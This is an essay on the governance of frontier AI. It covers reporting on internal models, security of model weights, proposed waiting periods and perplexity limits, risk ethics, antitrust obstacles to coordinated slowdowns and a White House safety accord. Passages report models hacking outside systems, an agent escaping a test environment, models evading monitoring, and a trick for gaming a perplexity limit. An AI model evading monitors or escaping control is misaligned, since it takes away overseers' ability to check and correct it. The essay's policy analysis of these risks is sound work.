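| Safety mitigations | Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | Whether the safeguards are likely to work |
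| Governance | Who has access, and which uses are forbidden? | How easily an insider could misuse a model |

Halden would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer this to adding a section to the documents that accompany a release, because those documents might leave out research that did not contribute to the released model. If a company can't answer everything, they would have it start with the first two questions in the table, a description of its safeguards, and the worrying behaviours it monitors and how it plans to respond to them.

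Delaney and colleagues organise their proposed reports like a criminal investigation, around means, motive and opportunity. For Larch, these would be its capabilities, any signs that it pursues unintended goals, and the permissions and monitoring that determine what it could do without being caught. The reports would cover similar points about employees.

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify a developer's report. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. This seems optimistic, since the record can be used that way only if the truth comes out, and companies with poor safeguards have the most to gain from overstating them.

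Outside access is a better answer. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators examine how a developer monitors its agents, what those agents are permitted to do and how well aligned the models are, which are hard to judge without direct access. But access that depends on a developer's goodwill has limits. In METR's four-company exercise, any participant could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend or that had little bearing on its conclusions. A legal duty to admit evaluators would make them less dependent on staying on good terms with the company.

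### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers might object that these reports would reveal trade secrets. Competitors could infer from a sudden shift of computing power to internal work that Halden had started a new training run. Charnock and colleagues would let companies publish summaries, delay sensitive details, and give the rest to regulators or to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements. Similarly, under chemical law's Process Safety Management standard, an employer can't use trade secrecy to withhold information from the people who analyse a plant's hazards, but it can require them to keep the information confidential.

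Confidential reports do not satisfy everyone who holds this view. METR believes the public should know what precautions a company takes, and independent experts should scrutinise them. Stix and colleagues would publish an outline of the safety rules but tell the public very little about the internal models, partly because news of one company's progress might make its rivals hurry. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the precautions and keep the details of capabilities confidential, although people can't judge whether precautions are adequate without some idea of the danger.

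The security objection is that describing Halden's monitoring could help an attacker, or Larch itself, evade it. Charnock and colleagues reply that describing general training methods reveals few weaknesses, so companies can be more open about them than about specific safeguards. Delaney and colleagues would put the material on insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators. Congress faced the same problem with chemical plants. In 1999 it restricted public access to the plants' estimates of worst-case accidents, because terrorists might have used them to choose targets, but it still required the plants to give the estimates to the government.

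Disclosure might also discourage companies from investigating themselves, since they would have to report whatever they found. This resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to triggers based on dangerous properties. Requiring certain tests would help, because companies could no longer avoid bad findings by not testing.

Protecting a model's weights costs far more than reporting. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost of reporting, but they expect most of it to come from setting up the system, because large developers already produce much of the material. For protecting weights, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, have defined five levels of security, from stopping amateur hackers to resisting the most capable states. Stix and colleagues suggest reaching at least the fourth level by the time internal models can replace a top AI researcher. AI Frontiers describes the fifth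 as too expensive for any single company, and warns that strict measures, such as isolated networks, could slow research and put off talented staff.

These costs are also the reason not to leave security to the market. If someone steals Larch, Halden loses a commercial advantage, but other people suffer most of the harm from any attack that follows. Halden therefore has too little reason to pay for protection, especially if its competitors don't. AI Frontiers suggests that the government share intelligence about threats and help companies with the strictest measures. Taxpayers would then pay to guard a private company's property, which is easier to justify if the company gives something in return. Stix and colleagues propose that the company give the government a view of its internal models.

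## The view that developers owe duties about systems they have not yet built

Halden can secure, test and report on Larch because Larch exists. Some people think the company also has duties about Larch's successor, which in autumn 2027 is only a plan and a budget. The argument for these duties goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers expect their future systems to be more dangerous than today's, and say so in public.
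2. They decide whether to build those systems, and how fast.
3. Most of the people at risk have not agreed to it.
4. Nobody could undo the worst outcomes or compensate the victims.

Therefore, developers have duties about these systems now, while they can still choose not to build them.

There is plenty of evidence for premise 1. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fairly specific warning that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is vaguer in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), expecting "further transformative capabilities" without knowing what they will be. A vague warning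 may still be enough to create a duty, just as a builder who doesn't know whether there is a gas main under a street may have a duty to survey it before digging.

A sceptic could reply that companies have an interest in making their technology sound powerful. Amodei mentions that people have accused Anthropic of hype. Holding developers to their own warnings would also reward those who keep quiet, so it would be better to ask what a competent developer would foresee, whatever Halden has said.

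Premise 2 is true of each company's own plans, but no company controls what its rivals do. Premise 3 is hard to deny, because the people at risk include many who never use AI. A government could perhaps consent for its own citizens, but not for the citizens of other countries.

Premise 4 explains why these duties can't wait for a lawsuit. A developer could pay for some of the damage from a botnet, but nobody could pay for human extinction. Amodei and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz want to keep liability law but think it is not enough. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability law falls short because the incentives "do not line up".

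### Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

People often endanger others without their consent. Anyone who drives to work, for example, might hit a pedestrian. If everyone had a strict right against any risk from others, almost every activity would be wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. So a lack of consent can't be enough on its own to make a risk wrong.

*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two replies to the paralysis objection. One sets a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. The other denies that rights are absolute and requires people who infringe them to pay compensation. The paper finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the objection seems to defeat a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

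Utilitarians avoid the problem by adding up benefits and harms. But as the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out, this makes no moral distinction between taking a serious risk for your own gain and imposing that risk on someone else. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) looks for principles that respect the rights of both those exposed to a risk and those who impose it.

The problem of paralysis has less force here than usual, because a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would stop a handful of companies from doing one thing and would still allow everyday risks such as driving. Endörfer thinks compensation is likely to be very important in justifying highly beneficial but risky activities, because banning them all would mean giving up very large benefits. If so, a risk of extinction is harder to justify than an ordinary risk of the same size,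 because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

Philosophers also disagree about whether to judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand or by what actually happens to them. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) discusses this for contractualism, the theory that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects. Judging by outcomes makes it hard to justify a new road, because the road will almost certainly kill somebody. The paper defends judging by outcomes as still viable, but acknowledges that it seems to forbid many valuable activities.

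The risk of extinction differs from the road example because either everyone would die or no one would. A defender of Halden could therefore say that everybody shares the danger and the hope of benefits, so the company isn't sacrificing a few unlucky people for the rest. That is reasonable, but Halden's shareholders would get a much larger share of the benefits than a farmer in Malawi, who faces the same danger.

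### A 1% chance, by a safety regulator's standard

Suppose that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next ten years. If the risk is the same each year, each person's annual risk of dying this way is about

0.01 ÷ 10 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public who live with an industrial hazard. The AI risk would be ten times that limit. Even when a risk is below the limit, the operator must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, until it is so small that regulators consider it broadly acceptable. HSE first set out this approach for nuclear power in 1988.

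The comparison assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the ten years. If all of it fell in the tenth year, the risk would be zero for nine years and then 1 in 100. The comparison also treats the whole industry as one factory. If five developers contributed equally, each would impose an annual risk of 1 in 5,000, which is still twice the ceiling. With ten developers, each would be at the ceiling, but the total risk to the public would be the same.

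HSE's ceiling also limits the risk to one person, regardless of how many others would die in the same accident. HSE is stricter about large accidents, and proposed treating one that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit for an accident that kills everyone would presumably be much lower. However, AI may offer larger benefits than a chemical plant, and people often accept higher risks for larger benefits. Patients do this when they agree to surgery, although they are choosing for themselves.

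The 1% figure is the weakest part of the comparison because there is no record of past superintelligences to base it on, whereas engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from data on thousands of valves. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, the safety engineers Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticize how people use such targets even in ordinary industry.

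People who have thought for years about the risk of an AI catastrophe disagree widely about how large it is. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers an AI apocalypse the likely result of Anthropic's plan. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger speculative and leave open the possibility that the risk is zero.

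The industry as a whole would meet HSE's ceiling if the ten-year risk of catastrophe were 0.1% or less. Anyone who uses this standard to defend the current pace therefore has to be quite confident that catastrophe is very unlikely, not just unsure whether it is possible.

### What Halden would have to do

Duties about future systems range from writing a report to abandoning the project. For Larch's successor, from mild to strict, Halden might have to:

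- publish its forecast of the new model's abilities before training starts;
- admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's, to check its plans and training methods;
- wait for a fixed period before letting the new model help to build the one after it;
- postpone training until it has specific safeguards;
- stay below a capability limit shared with other developers until people can monitor such models well enough;
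- limit the computing power it spends on AI research;
- stop building more capable models.

The milder duties mainly require honesty and don't restrict Halden much. The stricter ones require a judgement about whether people have enough time to make the next model safe.

### Amodei's waiting period

In a September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down. Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. By 2026 the models could do both, and AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. Amodei believed that if developers spent even "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reached critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier company, then coordinating among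 companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Amodei (November 2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law with five principles:

1. companies assess the risks of their models;
2. outsiders test and audit the models;
3. embedded evaluators work inside the companies;
4. a speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding;
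5. the frontier as a whole advances at a safe pace.

Several of these duties would apply before a product exists. For example, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block training that posed an unacceptable risk.

The most original part is the speed limit, which would require a company that finishes a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version on its own, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest phase, in which a model learns to predict text.

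Suppose Halden finishes Larch's successor on 1 March 2028. It could use the new model for capabilities research from 15 March under Anthropic's rule, but not until some time between 30 April and 30 May under the proposed law. In the meantime, its researchers could keep working with Larch.

For this reason, the wait delays progress less than one might expect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the wait's effects on three milestones. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.

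| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

These estimates are very uncertain, and they are not independent, because both come from models by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works. But they suggest a gap between Amodei's aim and his proposal. In Gould and Bostock's results, the first 14 days of waiting delay superintelligence by 37 days, and the next 46 delay it by another 89. If further waiting added delay at the second rate, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting about six months. Amodei's proposed agency could require a wait that long,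 but Anthropic's 14 days are far shorter.

In Lifland's model, the six-week delay to pretraining does even less, postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait as useful practice. A company that has never waited doesn't know which of its teams will try to get around the rule.

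### OpenAI's proposed limits

Pachocki proposes that developers agree to limit their models to a certain level until people reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki would base the limit on perplexity "and other measurements". One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

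Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose that the next three tokens are ones to which Larch had given probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25%. The log-perplexity, also known as the loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

(−ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 − ln 0.25) ÷ 3 ≈ (0.22 + 0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77.

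The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2. On average, Larch's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between roughly two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the company's test data, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects the next transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.7. If these scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76, and would be about 50% at 0.68 to 0.7.

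These small changes in the number accompany large changes in ability, and the number does not show which abilities to expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

Perplexity also doesn't reflect anything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responds for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan's strongest example against a limit on loss is GPT-4.5,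 which had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It could also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a higher risk of misalignment.

Companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models each give the word "unhappy" a probability of 25%. One treats it as a single token and scores −ln 0.25, or 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 50%, and scores an average of 0.69. The predictions are equally good, but the lower score makes the second model look much better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic sooner. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard.

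A company might also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with any limit. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. A more serious problem is that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held. If the company then broke the limit, or someone stole the methods, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit.

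Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do more good than harm, especially as part of a larger set of rules. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. One good reason to keep perplexity among the measures is that it may partly track the danger Pachocki's limit is about, that people will lose the ability to monitor AI. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing down their reasoning.

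A week after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out a more general position. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

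That last statement accepts a duty about a system nobody has built, and is stronger than anything in Pachocki's essay. But Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit is, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That seems too harsh, since OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, at a "real competitive cost". The pause shows that the company can stop for a while, but doesn't establish when it would have to.

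### Whether anything short of stopping is enough

Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Amodei wants to slow down, but Häggström argues that a driver who can't see the edge should stop the car. He also estimates that if six more generations of models lead to one that nobody can stop, a 14-day wait for each generation gains humanity 84 days.

Häggström knows that Amodei wants the whole industry to wait longer, but objects to making the wait depend on rivals. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. Some supporters of this view call their proposal SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

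Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He and Häggström therefore agree that a developer must stop under some conditions, but disagree about whether those conditions hold and who bears the burden of proof. Amodei would continue unless safety looks impossible, while Häggström would stop because nobody has shown that it is possible. The worked example above supports Häggström on the burden of proof, since regulators normally expect the operator of a hazardous plant to show that it is safe. The example doesn't settle whether stopping alone would reduce the danger.

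### "Someone else will build it anyway"

The main objection to all these duties is that a careful developer who slows down will lose its lead to a careless one, or to China. Anthropic makes its own version of this argument, quoted in Lawfare, when it calls its work a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

The following example, including its percentages, is invented to show how the objection works and what it depends on. Suppose that either Halden or a careless rival will be first to build superintelligence.

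| | Chance that Halden is first | Risk of disaster if Halden is first | Risk if the rival is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden keeps its pace | 80% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Halden slows down alone | 60% | 1% | 10% | 4.6% |
| Halden slows down and the rival takes more care | 60% | 1% | 7% | 3.4% |

When Halden slows down alone, its own model becomes safer but the world becomes more dangerous. The world becomes safer if Halden's example or a shared rule makes the rival somewhat more careful. The objection therefore depends on how much safer Halden is than its rival, how much of its lead it would lose, and how the rival would respond.

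Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy is meant to make companies compete on safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. But he also admits that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this makes the strategy a bad trade-off, because Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as safety, and its safety standards are still "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example.

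Those who want to stop dispute the numbers in the table. If Halden's model would be almost as dangerous as its rival's, having Halden finish first does little good. They also hope for a much larger response from others than is assumed in the last row. If Halden stopped completely and nothing else changed, the overall risk in this example would rise to 10%. So the case for stopping alone depends heavily on the "Raise Awareness" part of SURA, unless the time gained is itself very valuable or, as Häggström thinks, the duty holds regardless of what others do.

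China is a harder case because an American law would not bind its developers. Amodei would maintain export controls on chips to preserve the American lead, and use some of that lead to be careful. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That lead is enough if safety takes an extra year or two, but Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the lead. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. That plan gives up some of the lead for a better chance of an agreement, and nobody knows how China would respond.

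The objection gives Halden a reason not to slow down alone, but not to hide forecasts, refuse evaluators or oppose rules that would bind its rivals too. If Halden sincerely believes competition prevents it from slowing down, it should especially want such rules. Altman and Brockman similarly argue for shared limits, which would keep careful companies from falling behind.

### The cost of delay

Slowing AI development may also lead to more deaths. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each year of delay will mean more deaths from diseases that AI would have cured.

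About 60 million people die every year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of these deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then result in 30 million more deaths. If developers used the year to reduce the chance of killing everyone from 1% to 0.5%, they would save 40 million lives in expectation, which is 0.5% of the world's 8 billion people. The delay would be worth it, but not by much. If they only reduced the chance to 0.9%, they would save 8 million and the delay would do more harm than good.

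This calculation probably overstates the harm of waiting. New treatments need trials and take years to reach most patients, and doctors and researchers can keep using existing models while developers delay the next one. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting technical progress. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out but very little if a cure came a year late. And it adds all lives into one total, although a dying patient might accept a risk that a healthy child's parents would refuse.

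The objection is still serious, because it means that a delay is justified only if developers use it well. To fulfil its duty, Halden would have to spend the 90 days finding out whether Larch's successor was safe, rather than simply waiting, and be prepared to extend the delay if it could not tell.

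## The view that governments, not developers, should set the duties

Suppose Halden waits 90 days, finds nothing seriously wrong with Larch's successor and puts it to work. The people who bear the remaining risk had no say in that decision. According to the fourth position, this is a problem even if Halden was careful, because a private company has no standing to decide how much danger the public should accept. On this view, legislatures, regulators and courts should decide, and Halden should do what they require.

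Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, defends a version of this view in reply to Amodei's September essay. Karpf, who teaches political communication, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and believes that Amodei is sincere. The objection is to letting the industry police itself or shape its own rules. Critics like Karpf tend to make three claims together, although any of them could be true without the others:

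- developers are biased judges in their own case;
- even an unbiased developer would have no mandate to choose risks for other people;
- rules written with developers' help tend to suit developers.

### Bias

John Locke argued in 1689 that people should not judge their own cases, because self-love makes them partial. In the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that this applies to Amodei because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf adds that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

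"Cannot" seems too strong. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". However, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay may not have hurt it much. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, it is better evidence of bias than the date of a share sale, because it concerns an actual safety decision.

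Bias is a reason for outside oversight, but the overseer doesn't have to be a government. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires bank supervisors and backs them with the threat of huge fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning $80,000 would eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from people who had invested in the company. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

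Evaluators without legal powers have been useful. For example, METR's David Rein found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's security systems. But he could not have ordered Anthropic to fix them, and Anthropic could have refused to let him in.

### Mandate

Even if Halden's directors owned no shares and judged every risk correctly, that might not entitle them to decide for everyone. The philosopher David Estlund puts the objection well in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know that an operation would help a patient, but still needs the patient's permission.

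Halden can't ask eight billion people for permission, and if all of them had to agree, one refusal would stop it. Democracies deal with this by letting people elect, criticise, challenge in court and remove those who make the rules. Nobody outside Halden can remove its directors for taking too much risk with other people's lives.

One objection to requiring a mandate is that companies such as car makers and chemical plant operators routinely expose strangers to risk without one. However, they work within limits that public bodies have set, such as crash standards and the HSE's ceiling on the risk from industrial hazards. The case for requiring a mandate is strongest where the possible harm is very large and no public body has yet set a limit, which is roughly Halden's situation with Larch's successor.

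This view limits what a developer may do even before the government acts, though people sometimes take it to mean that a developer may do as it likes until then. If Halden has no standing to impose a serious risk on the public, Congress's failure to pass a law doesn't give it that standing. Halden needs someone's permission to add to the danger, but not to reduce it.

### Rules that suit the companies that helped to write them

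The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit, which is now called regulatory capture. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* gives the example of drug companies designing an approval process so costly that nobody can bring a cheap generic drug to market. It argues that safety would be the excuse for regulatory capture in AI, and that restrictions on open-source models would be one result.

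Some developers have asked for binding law. Amodei has proposed that the government should "have the power to block or deter deployment" of models it considers too risky, as quoted in The New Republic. In November he followed this with principles for a statute. Altman has welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements.

Critics discount these requests for several reasons. The New Republic points out that Amodei made his proposal as Anthropic neared a valuation of $1 trillion and prepared to go public. Karpf thinks Amodei only supports regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, since Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already does. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) reported that Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson thought "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of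 companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

Amodei knows about the accusation of regulatory capture and says Anthropic has supported regulation despite it. The accusation is hard to verify because a company that already runs a sensible test will want its rivals to run it too, and so will someone who only cares about safety. It may help to ask whether a rule would disadvantage its proposer. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would delay Anthropic whenever it finished a much more capable model. But a limit on the pace of the whole frontier could also protect whichever company is ahead from being overtaken.

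A bad motive doesn't make a rule bad. Legislators can listen to Halden's engineers and then have someone else write the bill. They can also use laws Halden had no part in writing. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who has said the agency could be much more aggressive in holding the industry liable for the harms its products cause.

### Slow legislatures and dangerous governments

The main practical objection is that governments are too slow. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now produce most of the big AI companies' code, whereas Congress can take several years to act. He accepts that slowness is often good, because governments have "grave powers", but the technology may change completely while they deliberate. Larch goes from the start of training to general release in about eight months. A bill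 about it introduced when training began could easily still be in committee at its release.

Legislators also know less. Halden's staff can test an unreleased model, and members of Congress may not know it exists.

These are good arguments against writing technical details into a statute. They are weaker against having a legislature set the basic duties and an agency fill in the details, which is how the United States regulates chemical plants. The agency could change a threshold without a new vote, and the law could require companies to tell the agency about their internal models. Until the law passes, promises by companies can partly fill the gap, and a supporter of the fourth position can welcome them while denying that they are enough.

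The more worrying objection is that governments misuse power. A government that can block dangerous models can also block the models of a company it dislikes, or approve a friend's model too easily. Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", so an administration could plausibly treat Anthropic's applications less favorably than a rival's. The US government's past campaign against encryption software shows that officials can also do damage without a grudge.

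Governments have interests too. According to Basu, President Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. If bias disqualifies Halden, it should also count against an administration that wants to win the AI race. The difference is that voters and judges can correct a government if the law gives them the means, such as published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. Without these, an official who takes over the decision may be as unaccountable as Halden.

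### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Some people would like developers to solve the problem among themselves while governments catch up. In the United States, that may be illegal.

Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements to fix prices or limit output are usually illegal whatever the reason for them. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which compares an agreement's harm to competition with its benefits to competition. The consequences for a 90-day wait are roughly these:

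- If Halden waits on its own, it has made no agreement and is safe.
- If Halden and its main rival agree to wait, their customers get better models later than competition would have delivered them, and someone may sue.
- If Congress requires the wait, both companies can comply without fear.
- If the two companies lobby Congress together for such a law, they are generally safe, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961.

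Safety is a weaker defence against antitrust claims than one might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because antitrust law's rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition itself is bad for the public.

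Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and made this agreement mostly in public and on a single day, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably to Amodei. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described the pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

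The subscribers may struggle to prove that there was an agreement, because courts want evidence of an actual deal and praising a competitor's essay falls short of that. Their lawyers don't oppose slowing down, however. They accept that each company may do so independently, and that companies may ask for regulation or even for an exemption. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements between powerful companies control its safety. This is close to Karpf's argument, with antitrust law as the means of enforcing it.

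Amodei had expected the problem and asked the government to mediate between the labs or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. They may both be right, because exchanging test results is much easier to defend than agreeing on a release date. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

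The request for an antitrust exemption has little support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

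Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) would agree with Miller. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked them in November whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. The most common answer was that Congress should not create an exemption but agency guidance would help. For example, companies could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it.

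Their reasons varied. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited the engineers' case and doubted that the agencies had the authority or the expertise to trade off competition against safety. A third thought major developers had already shown that their incentives don't lead them to protect the public, and wanted regulation in advance. At least one expert was open to an exemption. The Chamber did not publish a count, so the answers show the range of expert opinion better than they show how common each view was.

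### The White House accord

On 29 September, eleven days after the subscribers sued, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a joint commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The text is about a page long. It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes it at length. Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit to four layers of control:

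1. They monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

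Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

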